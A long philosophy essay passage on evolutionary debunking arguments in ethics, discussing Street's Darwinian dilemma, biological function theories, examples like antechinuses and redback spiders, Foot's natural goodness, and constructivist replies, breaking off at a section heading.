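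This evidence counts more against a detailed inherited morality than against the weaker claim that Street makes. People's judgements can change rapidly while their underlying tendencies stay stable, and two societies may share an aversion to killing but disagree about whom it is wrong to kill. It seems very likely that we would have had different values if we had evolved like lions. But the first half of her dilemma concludes that *most* of our values are off track. That follows only if selection fixed most of their content, and the evidence for that is weak. She could appeal to culture instead, since she thinks that any good causal explanation of our values would raise the same dilemma. She would then have to show that cultural change is also unrelated to moral truth, which isn't obvious, because people learn from one another partly by noticing evidence and inconsistency.

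### From our ancestors' values to our own

Biologists distinguish the ultimate causes of a trait, which lie in its evolutionary history, from the proximate causes, which operate within an organism's lifetime. Black-headed gulls, for instance, quickly remove broken eggshells from their nests. The ultimate explanation is that the white lining of the shells attracts predators, so ancestral gulls that removed the shells lost fewer chicks. A proximate explanation would describe how a gull recognises an eggshell and what prompts it to act.

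The philosopher Andreas Mogensen argued in 2015 that debunkers confuse how our moral capacities evolved with how we use them. Even if moral truth played no part in the evolution of these capacities, people today might form their moral beliefs by recognising moral truths, through reasoning or intuition.

Levy and Levy (2016), in *The Debunking Challenge to Realism*, accept the distinction between ultimate and proximate causes but deny that it defeats the argument. Ultimate causes do not settle what the proximate causes are, but they are evidence about them, because we inherit our traits from our ancestors. For example, the Swainson's thrush breeds in North America and winters further south. If biologists discovered that its migration evolved when the two climates were much more alike, they would have reason to doubt that the birds follow a rigid programme to fly south, and to suspect that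 they respond to differences in climate. Similarly, debunkers can argue that if our ancestors' ways of forming moral beliefs did not track moral truth, and we inherited them, then ours probably don't track it either. This version of the argument is better than the one Mogensen attacks, but its conclusion is only probable.

How probable this is depends partly on how flexible our inherited capacities are. Evolved traits can be very sensitive to the environment. A fruit fly's eye normally has about 1,000 light-receptor cells, but about 1,100 if the fly develops at 15°C and only 750 at 30°C. Levy and Levy suggest that people in the right surroundings might similarly revise their judgements in the direction of moral truth, which would partly support defenders of reflection. But flexible judgements can also get worse. The abolition of slavery was surely an improvement, yet Street would point out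 that we rely on our present values when we say so. A realist still has to explain why revision tends to lead towards the truth.

Mogensen still thinks that evolution can cast doubt on our moral beliefs, but his thesis, *Evolutionary debunking arguments in ethics* (2014), bases a different argument on accidents of ancestry. Whales have horizontal tail fins and fish have vertical ones, though horizontal fins give whales no special advantage in the water. Whales descend from land mammals that ran by bending their spines up and down, and selection adapted this movement for swimming. If our moral outlook similarly depends on which animals we happen to descend from, creatures with other ancestors might have different moral intuitions, and Mogensen argues that this can undermine our confidence in ours. His argument makes better use of Street's imagined lions than her own does, because it doesn't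 require selection to have been indifferent to moral truth, though it does require us to take seriously disagreement with creatures that have never existed.

### Whether the argument proves too much

In *Debunking Evolutionary Debunking*, Vavova grants the evolutionary history and asks why it should make us give up any belief. One answer is that we have no good reason, independent of our moral beliefs, to think those beliefs are true. Requiring an independent reason seems fair, since a person can't defend a suspect belief by repeating it, but perception would fail the same test. If we set aside everything we have learned through our senses, we can't show that they are reliable. We would also have to set aside the theory of evolution, which rests on observation. On this reading, the argument leads to doubt about everything, and evolution plays no special part in it.

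Vavova thinks debunkers should instead claim that evolution gives us good reason to believe we are mistaken. For this they must show that the values selection favoured differ from the true ones. Perhaps it was once advantageous to distrust people who looked different, but this is an example of such a difference only if we assume that racial discrimination is wrong. If debunkers may use moral beliefs like this one, so may realists, who will reply that survival is good and pain is bad. Without any moral beliefs, we have no idea what morality requires and cannot tell whether evolved values depart from it.

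A 2011 Harvard course handout, *Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street's Darwinian Dilemma*, describes the common response that if Street has refuted realism about reasons for action, she has also refuted realism about reasons for belief, a conclusion that is much harder to accept. Street believes that her dilemma extends that far. Vavova objects that the extended argument undermines itself, because it gives us a reason to believe that we cannot trust our beliefs about reasons for belief.

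In *Debunking Debunking's Debunkers*, Katzke counts Vavova's charge of global scepticism among the most compelling objections to Street, but sides with Street. There is certainly room for a reply, because Vavova's two principles are not the only ones possible. As the pill for the belief about baobabs showed, a belief can lose its justification without any evidence that it is false, if its cause would have produced it whether or not it was true. This principle does not undermine perception, because the best explanation of why I see a tiger usually includes a tiger. But the best explanation of why I want to return a favour seems to need no moral truth.

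But the reply still needs an assumption about morality. If moral truths were truths about what sustains cooperation, then selection for cooperative feelings would not resemble the pill. To say that moral truth had no influence on selection, debunkers must assume that moral truth is something else. They need some view about what rightness is, even if they don't have to know which acts are right. *The Real Problem with Evolutionary Debunking Arguments* argues that debunkers equivocate between two readings of their central claim, one plausible but irrelevant to justification and the other relevant but false.

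Even if debunkers can defend their assumption, Vavova has identified a problem with challenging all our beliefs at once. She proposes as a rule of thumb that the more ambitious a debunking argument is, the weaker it will be, because it leaves us with fewer beliefs by which to recognise our mistakes. In one experiment, employers responded differently to otherwise identical CVs depending on whether the applicant had a stereotypically white or Black name. This is good evidence of bias, whether or not the bias evolved, because we already know that a name has nothing to do with how well someone will do a job. A critic who singles out one human value can use the others to show what is wrong with it, but Street's first conclusion, that most of our values are off track, leaves very few to use.

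## Staying alive and leaving descendants pull in different directions

On the organic account, value comes from what keeps an individual alive, but step 2 of the combined argument shifts to what helped its ancestors leave descendants. Staying alive and leaving descendants often require the same behaviour, since a starved animal can't breed. But in some species breeding kills the animal, and in others most individuals live healthy lives without breeding at all. If survival and reproduction can differ this much, values that serve one need not serve the other, and step 2 does not follow from step 1.

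### Animals that die to breed, and animals that never breed

Antechinuses are small, insect-eating marsupials from Australia. The males mate in a single season, at about eleven months old, and all die within three weeks. According to *Evidence for adaptive explanations of semelparity in animals* (Fisher and Salguero‐Gómez, 2026), testosterone rises when the male matures and sets off a surge of stress hormones. These suppress his immune system and break down his tissues, until he dies of bleeding and infection. Only castrated males survive. The others die no matter how often they have mated, so exhaustion isn't the direct cause.

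In return, the male gains the stamina to search for mates without eating or sleeping and to mate for 12 to 14 hours at a time, which keeps his rivals away from the female. Breeding males of one species eventually cannot get enough food to maintain themselves, according to *Response of the Agile Antechinus to Habitat Edge, Configuration and Condition*.

The male would give up very little if he were about to die anyway. That may be true of Pacific salmon, which are unlikely to survive a second long migration upstream. But female antechinuses share the males' nests and home ranges, and they can live for two years and breed twice. Fisher and Salguero‐Gómez therefore attribute the males' deaths to competition over paternity rather than to a dangerous environment. Across 52 species of insect-eating marsupials, males were less likely to survive mating in species with larger testes and longer copulations,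 both signs that the sperm of several males compete.

While mating, a male redback spider flips his body into the female's mouth, and she may begin to eat him. He draws his vital organs towards the front of his body, which keeps him alive for longer while he transfers sperm. *Functional morphology of immature mating in a widow spider* explains that males that the female eats father a larger share of her young, because they mate for longer and she is less likely to mate again. The male protects his organs, but only for the few minutes in which staying alive helps him fertilise eggs.

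Sterile ant workers show the opposite pattern, since a worker may live a long and healthy life but leave no descendants. Kin selection can still shape her behaviour, because the queen she feeds is usually her mother.

These are extreme cases. Fisher and Salguero‐Gómez estimate that only about 0.5% of named animal species are known to breed just once. But they place these species at one end of a continuum, because effort spent on present offspring generally reduces a parent's chance of surviving to have more. Among desert woodrats in Death Valley, for example, larger females have more young, but in hot years their size kills them after they have raised a litter. In models, a smaller female survived such a year but had fewer young over two seasons.

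An organism's need to stay alive therefore doesn't explain why the antechinus goes without food or why the redback somersaults. Both males behave about as badly as they could by the norms of Barandiaran and Egbert's model, which favour moving away from breakdown.

### Two theories of what a trait is for

Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but only the pumping is their function. Philosophers of biology disagree about why, and two of their theories correspond roughly to fitness and viability.

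On the selected-effects theory, a trait's function is the effect that led natural selection to favour it in the past. Pumping is a function of the heart because animals whose hearts pumped well left more descendants. The heart's noise made no such difference, so it isn't a function. Mossio, Saborido and Moreno (2009), in *An Organizational Account of Biological Functions*, acknowledge that this theory also explains how a trait can malfunction. A heart that can't pump still has the function of pumping, because its function depends on what ancestral hearts did. For the same reason, a trait's present usefulness is irrelevant to its function. If a mutation gave one animal a new enzyme that saved its life, the enzyme would have no function until selection had acted on it.

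The organisational theory of Saborido, Mossio and Moreno (2011), set out in *Biological organization and cross-generation functions*, concerns what a trait does for the living animal. A trait has a function if it helps maintain the organisation of a system, if that organisation helps produce and maintain the trait, and if the system consists of different structures that depend on one another and together maintain the whole. The heart meets these conditions because it circulates the blood that feeds every organ, including itself, and the other organs keep it alive. A candle flame has no distinct parts that contribute in different ways, so nothing in it has a function.

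Both theories give the heart the same function, but they differ on the redback's somersault. On the selected-effects theory, the somersault's function is to secure paternity, if that is why it spread. Research on the related brown widow, whose males also somersault, supports this explanation. *Alternative mating tactics in brown widow spiders* used X-ray scans of pairs frozen while mating. The somersault didn't change how the male's sperm-transferring organs worked or help them reach deeper, so its advantage probably comes from what happens when the female eats him.

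Under the organisational theory, the somersault has no function in the male because it destroys the organisation that produced it. Since it has no function to fail at, it doesn't count as a malfunction either.

These answers need not conflict, because a biologist who asks why male redbacks somersault needs to know the history, while a physiologist who asks what keeps a redback alive needs to know what its organs do now. The choice of theory matters much more if functions are supposed to show what is good for the animal. Corti (2023), in *Organizational normativity and teleology*, doubts that even the organisational theory can show this. The theory's defenders argue that an organism's parts ought to work in certain ways because otherwise the organism would cease to exist. Corti replies that this is only a fact about causes, and that it doesn't follow that anything ought to happen. A norm follows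 only if one adds that continuing to exist is good for the organism. Jonas would have added this, but the norm would then come from his view of life and not from the theory of functions.

### Whether moral virtue is a natural good

The British philosopher Philippa Foot thought that functions do show what is good, in people as well as in plants. Moosavi explains and defends her view in *From Biological Functions to Natural Goodness*. An oak needs deep roots to flourish, so an oak without them is defective whatever anyone thinks. Foot argued that moral virtue is good in people in the same way, because they need it to flourish as human beings. If she was right, moral judgements can be true partly because of facts about what living things need, and those facts are not just a reason to distrust the judgements.

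Foot judged living things by the characteristic life of their species. For plants and animals, that life consists of self-maintenance, development and reproduction, so her standard is not the same as viability. A castrated male antechinus outlives every other male of his generation, but he is defective by Foot's standard because he cannot breed. The standard for humans is more complicated because people can act for reasons. Foot did not think a person defective for giving up family life to do important work.

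Moosavi, in *Natural Goodness without Natural History*, argues that the standard should instead depend on facts about the individual organism. If we use a standard based on the species, we can misjudge an individual that has adapted successfully in a way other members of its species have not. This change brings natural goodness closer to the organic account, which also begins with the individual.

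William FitzPatrick objected to Foot's approach in 2000 and restates the objection in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Biology and Appeals to Natural Teleology in Ethics*. He argues that we can distinguish a trait's function from its lucky side effects only by finding out which effects led selection to favour it. Selection favours traits that spread copies of the genes behind them. These traits often benefit the animal, but only because animals that do well tend to pass on more genes. Welfare is irrelevant when it doesn't help spread genes. FitzPatrick concludes that our functions are ultimately directed at passing on genes, which has little to do with ethics. They might have been a guide to our good if a benevolent designer had made us.

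Elephant seals are one of his examples. The males fight for control of a harem, and the females mate only with the dominant male. Fighting spread because males that fought had more offspring, even though it injures the seals and sometimes kills them. Micah Lott, who defends Foot, replies that reproduction is part of a seal's flourishing, so a fight could promote its flourishing despite the injuries.

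Lott's reply works less well for ants, where queens and sterile workers are in conflict over how many males and females the colony raises. Female ants develop from fertilised eggs and males from unfertilised ones. If the queen has mated only once, a worker's genetic similarity to her sisters is three quarters, but to her brothers only one quarter. The queen's similarity to both her sons and her daughters is one half. Selection can therefore favour workers that raise extra sisters, and queens that resist them. Moosavi notes that the workers' behaviour has an evolutionary function even though it does not increase the number of offspring that either the worker or the colony produces. It is hard to see whose flourishing this behaviour serves.

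Moosavi replies to FitzPatrick that we can distinguish functions from accidents without appealing to a history of selection. On the organisational theory, a trait's function is what it contributes to the organism's upkeep, which is closer to how physiologists and neuroscientists use the word "function". This theory alone would not help Foot, because violence and deception may help a person stay alive. Moosavi therefore argues that ascribing organisational functions requires an idea of doing well that is richer than staying alive.

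Panic disorder is one piece of evidence for this. A panic attack makes people watch their bodies anxiously for signs of another and avoid situations where they might learn that their fears are mistaken. These responses are distinct parts of the disorder that help keep it going, but preserving it isn't their function. Moosavi concludes from this that a function must benefit the system it belongs to.

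Laron syndrome is meant to show that the benefit can't simply be a longer or safer life. People with the syndrome don't respond to growth hormone. They have dwarfism and obesity and are prone to some metabolic and neurological problems, but they have a normal lifespan and a much lower risk of cancer and type 2 diabetes. Doctors still regard their hormone receptors as defective. Moosavi thinks this is because the insensitivity hinders growth and development, which are also parts of flourishing.

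The example shows that medicine has standards other than survival. But it is weak evidence for flourishing in particular, because the selected-effects theory explains the diagnosis at least as easily. Selection presumably favoured receptors that respond to growth hormone, which these receptors fail to do.

Moosavi must also explain how anyone can know what human flourishing consists of. On Moosavi's own view, biology can't settle this, because flourishing depends partly on reasoning well about how to live. Moosavi's *Neo-Aristotelian Naturalism and the Evolutionary Objection* presents the underlying difficulty as a dilemma. If natural goodness means whatever evolution favoured, it clearly belongs to nature, but it may include xenophobia or infanticide. If it means whatever our considered moral judgements approve of, it may no longer be natural. Defining it by those judgements also doesn't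 answer Street, who thinks evolution may have distorted them. The organisational theory can support Foot's claim that organisms have a good distinct from spreading their genes, but it can't show that people reliably judge what that good requires of them morally.

### Whether reproduction is a kind of self-maintenance

A defender of step 2 might try to reconcile viability with fitness by treating reproduction as self-maintenance on a larger scale. The organisational theory needs to explain reproduction anyway, because reproductive traits have functions. Semen, for example, does not help maintain the male that produces it, and the offspring it helps create did not produce it, so it seems to fail the theory's conditions in both animals.

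The philosopher Craig Delancey responded by distinguishing two kinds of function, one for traits that sustain an individual and one for traits that produce new instances of themselves in other individuals. Other philosophers have treated a whole species or lineage as a self-maintaining system. Delancey objects that species have no clear boundaries or stable form, and that it is hard to see how a species' own organisation could hold it together the way an animal's does.

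Saborido and colleagues propose counting a parent and its offspring as one self-maintaining organisation. An adult animal looks very different from the embryo it grew from and consists largely of different material, but we regard them as the same organism because each stage passed its organisation to the next through an unbroken material connection. Parents also pass their organisation to their offspring through a material connection, since part of the parent's body becomes part of the offspring's. Whether we consider the individual or the pair is then only a question of "zooming". On this view, semen has a function because it helps maintain the pair's organisation for longer.

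This may be a good explanation of what semen is for, but it changes what has to survive. The redback's somersault could now count as self-maintenance, even though the spider dies, because it helps to continue an organisation that includes his young. Jonas's argument was about an individual's stake in its own existence. There is no reason to think that anything matters to a parent and its offspring as a pair beyond what matters to each of them. The pair's good also wouldn't settle conflicts within a family. Two chicks that compete for food both continue their parent's organisation, so the goal of continuing it doesn't determine which should eat. A sterile worker has no offspring to form a pair with, so her work would have to maintain some larger unit, such as the colony.

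Basl, in *A Trilemma for Teleological Individualism*, identifies a related problem for philosophers who believe that individual organisms have goals but groups and ecosystems do not. Theories that base goals on self-maintenance can apply to groups too, as many of their defenders accept. Theories that base goals on natural selection would exclude groups only if selection acted on organisms alone, and Basl argues that none of the main theories of what selection acts on can justify that assumption. So neither approach guarantees that value belongs only to the individual whose life is at risk.

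Delancey's two kinds of function are less elegant, but they preserve the individual's stake in its own life. An organic account that adopted a similar division would have to accept that an interest in mates or young comes from something other than self-maintenance. That would settle a question Di Paolo thought Jonas had left open, but step 1 would then not explain these values.

### What remains of step 2

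Facts about fitness do not by themselves refute an account of value based on viability. The breeding season is bad for a male antechinus by the standard of his own survival, whatever selection favoured. A defender of that account can say that selection has distorted the animal's sense of his own good by drawing him strongly towards something that will kill him. Debunkers mostly worry that evolution has misled people about morality, but it could also mislead creatures about their own interests.

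This defence is a problem for the enactivists, who tie sense-making to an organism's continued existence. A breeding male antechinus persistently searches for females and guards them, but this behaviour helps him reproduce rather than survive. Enactivists must either deny that he is making sense of the females he pursues or accept that a creature can care about something besides staying alive. The second option is more plausible, and if it is right, precarious self-maintenance is not the only source of value.

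A priority that works against staying alive isn't always a mistake, either. A mother who runs into a burning house to save her child risks her life, and selection for parental care may help explain why she does it. Her priorities are distorted if the standard is her own survival, but hardly anyone would call them morally distorted.

The organic account does not protect our actual values from debunkers either. Knowing how a trait helps keep an animal alive does not tell us why its species came to have that trait. Selection is often a large part of the explanation, and it can act on any behaviour that varies and is heritable. *Crossing experiments suggest a simple genetic basis of complex male self-sacrifice phenotypes*, a study of widow spiders, is evidence that even the elaborate somersault can be inherited fairly simply. Even if human values get most of their content from culture, any part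 that came from selection spread because it helped our ancestors leave descendants, whether or not it also helped them live longer.

The organic account therefore cannot support step 2, which needs evidence about evolution instead. Selection doesn't require precarious creatures. It could act on beings that never need food or repair and cannot die, as long as they copy themselves at different rates, their inclinations affect those rates, and the copies inherit the inclinations. After many generations, most of the population would have whatever inclinations led to the most copying. A judge from that population would not have its survival at stake, but its values would have the kind of history that debunkers distrust.

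## Distorted compared with what standard?

A value with a suspect history may have nothing wrong with it. To call it distorted, a critic needs a standard to compare it with. Debunkers use moral truth, defenders of the organic account start from the organism's own good, and people who complain about a biased official usually have fairness in mind. A value can meet one of these standards and fail another.

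### Four standards, applied to one choice

Suppose an official has to share out blankets after a flood. People in the next village are colder, but she gives most of the blankets to her own village because its people are hers. Has the pressure to survive distorted her judgement?

If the standard is attitude-independent moral truth, her judgement is true as long as belonging to the same group really is a reason to help someone first, whatever caused her to think so. Otherwise she is wrong, even if everyone in both villages agrees with her and would still agree after long reflection. A debunker doesn't claim to know whether her judgement is true, but argues that she would have felt the same conviction either way.

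A value's history can't show by itself whether the value is distorted. Dale and Saad worry that an AI system trained to reject favouritism towards in-groups might then discard other beliefs with tribal origins, perhaps including warranted ones about the importance of friends and family. Loyalty to friends and contempt for foreigners may well have similar evolutionary roots, so deciding which to keep requires a moral standard.

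Another standard is what the person judging would value after reflection. If the official also believes that blankets should go to whoever needs them most, and would be ashamed to find that she had gone by anything else, she has made a mistake that she could discover by thinking. Another official might know all the facts, test her values against one another and still put her village first. If she shared out the blankets in the same way, she would not be making a mistake by this standard.

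Viability is a much narrower test, because it concerns only whether the choice helps keep the official alive. Favouring her own village might do so if grateful neighbours will feed her next winter, but it could be a serious misjudgement if the next village controls the only road to a hospital. The colder villagers matter only through their effect on her. By this test, if she gave a stranger the blanket she needed to survive the night, her compassion would have distorted her judgement.

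Finally, one can count everyone's good impartially, so that keeping someone warm matters equally whoever that person is. By this standard the official chose badly, since the blankets would have done more good next door. The standard might still allow some favouritism, for example if each official knew her own village's needs best and could deliver help there sooner. It is the closest of the four to what people ordinarily mean by being unbiased, and it is fairly easy to apply because one can find out who is cold. But impartiality is itself a moral view, so its defenders have to argue either that it is true whatever anyone thinks or that we would accept it on reflection. They also need an account of what is good for each individual. If they defined that good as viability and counted every organism, they would have to weigh the good of the bacteria in a patient's lungs against the patient's.

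An argument fails if it changes standards halfway through. If hungry people make decisions that they disown after a meal, hunger has led them away from their own considered values, but those values might still be false. A judge who was perfectly impartial between the two villages would be wrong about morality if morality requires some loyalty. In step 4, "unreliable" means unreliable as a guide to moral truth, so "less biased" in step 6 has to mean closer to moral truth.

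### How constructivists avoid the dilemma

Street prefers the standard of a person's own values after reflection. Near the end of her 2006 paper she writes a sentence that could almost have come from Jonas: "Before life began, nothing was valuable." Life then arose and began to value things. On her account, living creatures came to value certain things because creatures that did so tended to survive, not because they recognised a value that was already there.

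Her example is a broken bone. Realists and constructivists agree that breaking a bone is bad, and that natural selection would have led us to think so. Realists have to explain the coincidence that selection led us to a belief that is also true. Constructivists think that selection helped make us dislike broken bones, and that the badness of a broken bone consists in this dislike holding up when we test it against everything else we value, so they have no coincidence to explain. They can also leave the question of where our attitudes came from to scientists, because their view doesn't depend on the answer.

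This view still allows for error. On the version Street sketches without fully defending, a person's reasons are whatever that person would judge them to be in reflective equilibrium. A man who thinks he has reason to treat outsiders worse is mistaken if he would give up this belief in reflective equilibrium, however certain he feels now. Evolution could therefore have distorted some of his values, in the sense of putting them at odds with the rest, but it could not have distorted his outlook as a whole.

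### Where the organic account belongs

Jonas and Street both connect the beginning of value with the beginning of life. Street thinks that life contributed valuing, while on Jonas's organic account it contributed precariousness. Street's example of a woman called Ann shows why this difference matters.

Ann wants a long life, and would want to want one if she knew all the relevant facts. On the philosopher Peter Railton's theory, a long life is therefore part of what is good for her. If she changed so that she would no longer want to want it even with full information, it would stop being part of her good. Street classes this theory as antirealist because a change in Ann's attitudes changes what is good for her. Street contrasts it with a theory on which longevity would be good for Ann even if she did not care about it and would not on reflection. That theory is realist, although longevity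 is an ordinary natural fact.

An organic account that identifies an organism's good with its viability resembles the realist theory. On this account, poisoned sugar is bad for a bacterium however strongly it attracts the bacterium, and starving is bad for a hunger striker however carefully she has thought about her cause. The Darwinian dilemma therefore applies. Selection probably favoured creatures that could detect what would kill them, so we may be good at knowing what would keep Ann alive. But it is a further claim that her good consists in staying alive. People find this claim obvious partly because they already value survival, and selection would have made them value it whether or not the claim was true.

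Barandiaran and Egbert calculated how close their model cell was to dying without consulting anyone's values, as a defender could point out. But the calculation measures distance from breakdown, and someone still has to add the judgment that being near breakdown is bad.

Another option is to make the claim true by definition, by using "good for an organism" to mean only "helps to keep it viable", as when we say that rain is good for a lawn. Evolution could hardly have distorted our judgment about that. But the claim would then imply nothing about what anyone has reason to do.

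A subtler proposal is that our actual attitudes fix what the word "good" refers to, and that it would refer to the same thing even if we valued something else. Street discusses this kind of proposal and does not count it as realism. If another community used "good" for whatever its own attitudes picked out, the two communities would mean different things by the word, and neither could accuse the other of a mistake. A defender who wants viability to be the real standard of an organism's good, and not just something we call "good", has to face the dilemma.

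### Whether a bacterium values anything

Some enactivists might say instead that value begins with the organism's own concern. This view would be closer to constructivism, and it would require the bacterium's sense-making to be an evaluative attitude, the kind of state that can make something valuable.

Street uses "valuing" broadly enough to include a bird's unreflective pull towards feeding its chicks. But even the simplest case she describes involves some primitive conscious experience of being pushed or pulled, which a Venus flytrap lacks. She allows that selection may have acted only on the systems that control behaviour, with the experience as a by-product, but the experience still separates valuing from a reflex.

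If bacteria feel nothing, as Thompson and Colombetti believe, they belong in the same category as the flytrap. Nothing would then have been valuable until some creature could feel, perhaps billions of years after the first cells. Street's remark that life arose and began to value leaves out that interval.

An enactivist could ask for a wider definition of valuing that includes any response an organism regulates for its own upkeep. Even then, the organic account wouldn't be constructivist, because its standard for mistakes is the organism's viability, whereas a constructivist tests some of a creature's attitudes against others. In the poisoned sugar example, the bacterium is attracted to sugar and has nothing like a separate wish to live that could count against the attraction. Swimming towards the poison is therefore no mistake by the standard of its attitudes, but it is a mistake on the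 organic account because the bacterium will die.

### Ethical inquiry as part of self-maintenance

A biological standard might be more acceptable if questioning the standard were itself part of the biology. Ney (2025) develops such an account in *Bio-Constructivism*, an Oxford doctoral thesis. Ney begins by arguing that theories that define virtue by evolutionary function, such as Herbert Spencer's in the nineteenth century, place some ways of life beyond ethical criticism. Ney calls this fault hypostatisation.

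It plainly makes sense to ask, "This would maximise my fitness, but why do it?" On a theory in which our capacities have the function of contributing to fitness, the question would make no sense, because a perfectly functioning person would maximise fitness and would, by definition, be acting rationally. If favouring her own village raised the official's fitness, then on this theory she would have nothing further to think about, and the colder villagers' complaint would be irrelevant.

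Ney compares this with Alasdair MacIntyre's reading of Homer. Achilles can ask whether a war-hero should fight after an insult to his honour, but he can't ask whether to live as a war-hero, because he has no other role from which to criticise that one. People today can step back from any of their roles, and a theory of ethics should explain how. The evolutionary theories also leave no room for criticising people's circumstances. If people who grow up amid fierce competition typically become ruthless, either ruthlessness is functional or the environment is unfit for human beings. Anyone who has already decided that ruthlessness is functional can't seriously consider whether the environment is unfit.

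This objection doesn't apply to Street, since she uses evolution to explain our values, not to decide which are right. But it would apply to an organic account that made viability the final standard. A hunger striker can sensibly ask whether she should stay alive, even if the answer is that she should.

Ney's own theory starts from the organisational account of function and emphasises regulation. A trait that contributes to self-maintenance has a function only if another part of the organism regulates the trait because it makes that contribution. This matters because human traits contribute in ways that often can't be measured on one scale. Boldness may win someone food and allies, for example, while caution keeps the same person out of danger. Biology provides no way to weigh these benefits against each other, so which of them counts as a trait's function depends on what the person's regulating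 systems promote.

One of those systems is ethical inquiry, in which people ask how to live and revise their answers. Ney considers it unique because it serves self-maintenance at every relevant level, from the individual to the lineage. A virtue is a character trait that performs its function, and that function depends largely on how ethical inquiry would regulate the trait if the inquiry worked as well as it could. A biologist therefore can't settle whether boldness is a virtue, and we have to find out by ordinary ethical argument. On this view, true ethical judgements describe biological facts that ethical inquiry helps to create.

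People in a community begin inquiry with judgements they already accept, and revise them under three kinds of constraint, which Ney calls consistency, thrivingness and shareability. The official might have to give up "my village first" because it conflicted with her other judgements, because people couldn't thrive by it, or because others couldn't share it. Whether her preference survives depends largely on who the others are, and it probably will if they are only her fellow villagers.

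Ney hopes for some agreement across communities and argues for it using analogies with other animals. One concerns tragedies of the commons, in which each user takes a little too much of a shared resource until everyone loses it. Virtues of justice can prevent this, so two villages that fish the same river have a reason to treat each other fairly. But this argument gives a stronger group less reason to be fair to people who have nothing it needs.

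Homer's Greeks are a hard case for bio-constructivism. As Ney reads the *Iliad*, they seem to have condemned sexual violence only when the woman had a Greek father or husband, and they regarded foreign women as prizes of war. Ney finds these views reprehensible, but bio-constructivism requires critics to start from the assumptions of the people they judge and look for mistakes in their reasoning. Ney thinks that inquirers who made no mistakes would agree on the broad outlines of justice, and leaves open whether they would agree on what makes a good life. Until someone shows where the Greeks went wrong in reasoning from their own assumptions, it is uncertain whether those outlines would have protected the women they captured.

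If the theory is right, step 4 doesn't follow from step 1. Values wouldn't be unreliable just because they are connected with staying alive, since a true ethical judgement would be one that inquiry reaches when it properly serves self-maintenance. Distortion would be a malfunction of that inquiry, as when panic stops a person from thinking.

Sacrifice is the weak point of Ney's view. Suppose a woman reflects as well as anyone could and decides to die for a stranger. Street can accept that she has good reason to. Ney has to find some level at which her death maintains something, or else conclude that her inquiry went wrong. Counting the lineage as part of what is maintained may explain a parent who dies for a child, but it doesn't obviously explain her decision. Her case is also a problem for a more speculative proposal in the thesis, which uses Evan Thompson's enactivism to explain why ethical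 judgements motivate people. On that proposal, all living things encounter their surroundings as good or bad, and people who judge that they ought to do something see doing it as contributing to self-maintenance. The woman doesn't seem to see her sacrifice that way.

### Coherent cruelty

The philosopher Allan Gibbard imagined a Caligula who wants above all to torture people for fun. This Caligula has made no factual mistakes, and his values fit together perfectly. If a person's reasons depend on the values they would keep after reflection, he has reason to torture people.

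Street accepts this conclusion in later work. She calls her view Humean constructivism, because it makes a person's reasons depend on whatever values that person happens to start with. Christine Korsgaard defends a Kantian version, on which some moral judgements are true from every possible standpoint. On her view, even Caligula would be wrong. If her argument worked, constructivists would avoid the problem, but Humeans think no such argument works.

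Street tries to make the conclusion easier to accept. She argues that hardly any real person could meet the conditions, since actual torturers hold false beliefs and have other values that conflict with their cruelty. If we imagined in full detail someone who did meet them, he would seem so alien that our intuitions about human beings might no longer apply. The rest of us would still have every reason to stop him.

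These replies reduce the problem without removing it. Ney quotes an interview in which Philippa Foot recalled how news of the concentration camps turned her towards moral philosophy. She wanted to be able to tell a Nazi that he was wrong, and thought that if morality merely expressed attitudes "there would simply be a stand-off". A constructivist can tell most Nazis that they are wrong, because their values probably wouldn't survive honest reflection, but a Humean constructivist still faces a stand-off with Caligula.

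The viability standard does no better, since Caligula's cruelty fails it only if the cruelty endangers him. The real Caligula's guards did kill him, but a more careful tyrant might die of natural causes. Ney's shareability constraint looks more promising, because Caligula's victims could hardly share his values, but it would first have to require that values be shareable between torturer and victim.

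Caligula is only one eccentric, whereas creatures that evolved to reason as we do but kept lion-like values would be a whole population. If these values survived reflection, a Humean constructivist would have to say that the males had reason to kill one another's young, though we might have reason to protect the cubs. Any of their values can be questioned, so this isn't quite the fault that Ney finds in Spencer. But if all their values support one another, questioning them won't give the creatures a reason to reject any.

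A realist can say that the lion-like creatures are wrong, but then has to consider that they might say the same of us, with equally little evidence. The drawback of constructivism is that it can't support the claim that the creatures are wrong. How serious that seems depends on whether one finds it worse to be unable to say that they are wrong or to be unable to rule out that we are.

### Whether evolution can undermine values that depend on attitudes

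Kahane relies on the same contrast when he holds that debunking arguments presuppose objective truth. Natural selection can be "off track" only if there is an objective evaluative truth that it failed to track. If evaluative truth instead depends on what we would value, selection's failure to track some further truth gives us no reason to doubt our values. A constructivist can therefore accept everything Street says about how our values evolved and still reject step 4 as a claim about our values in general.

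Dale and Saad reply that views of this kind are not fully immune. They consider a simple constructivism, on which moral facts are whatever a process of reflection would settle on given full information, and a person who believes that wasting food is always wrong. Suppose this process would eliminate the person's belief because of certain facts about evolution. The person might learn, for example, that the attitude evolved when food was scarce, and stop endorsing it where food is plentiful. Evidence for those facts is then evidence that wasting food is not always wrong.

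The evolutionary evidence here counts directly against the belief, unlike the evidence about the pill in the baobab example, but only because of the person's other attitudes. On this view, someone who reflected on the same history and still hated waste would be right to keep the belief. Evolution can therefore undermine particular values for particular people, but step 4 requires a much more general distrust.

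Constructivists also face pressure from ordinary moral thought. We speak as if moral claims were objective, and as if societies had made moral progress by correcting real mistakes. Dale and Saad point out that the more fully a constructivist tries to preserve this way of speaking, the harder it becomes to explain why arguments against objective moral truth don't also apply to the constructivist's version. Humean constructivists can respond by preserving less of it, but they must then accept conclusions like the one about Caligula.

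A deeper problem is that constructivism is itself a theory about value, and its defenders presumably think it is true whatever anyone's attitudes are. Evolution might have misled them about the theory too. Street anticipated this objection and replied by imagining an alien investigator that has the concept of a reason but values entirely different things from us. The alien reaches the same theory by the same arguments, including the Darwinian dilemma. If that is possible, the case for constructivism doesn't rest on our particular values. But the alien must share our standards for what counts as a good reason to believe something. Street admits that this complicates her reply, because she thinks the dilemma also threatens realism about those standards.

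## Whether the goodness of survival or the badness of pain answers the argument

According to step 3, what aids survival and reproduction need not be what is morally true. A realist can agree and still hope that the two largely coincide. Values shaped by selection would then often be correct, and step 4 would fail. But the realist has to explain why the two coincide. Some realists appeal to the goodness of survival, others to the badness of pain. Neither group needs the tracking account, on which our ancestors benefited from recognising moral truths.

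### Enoch's argument from survival

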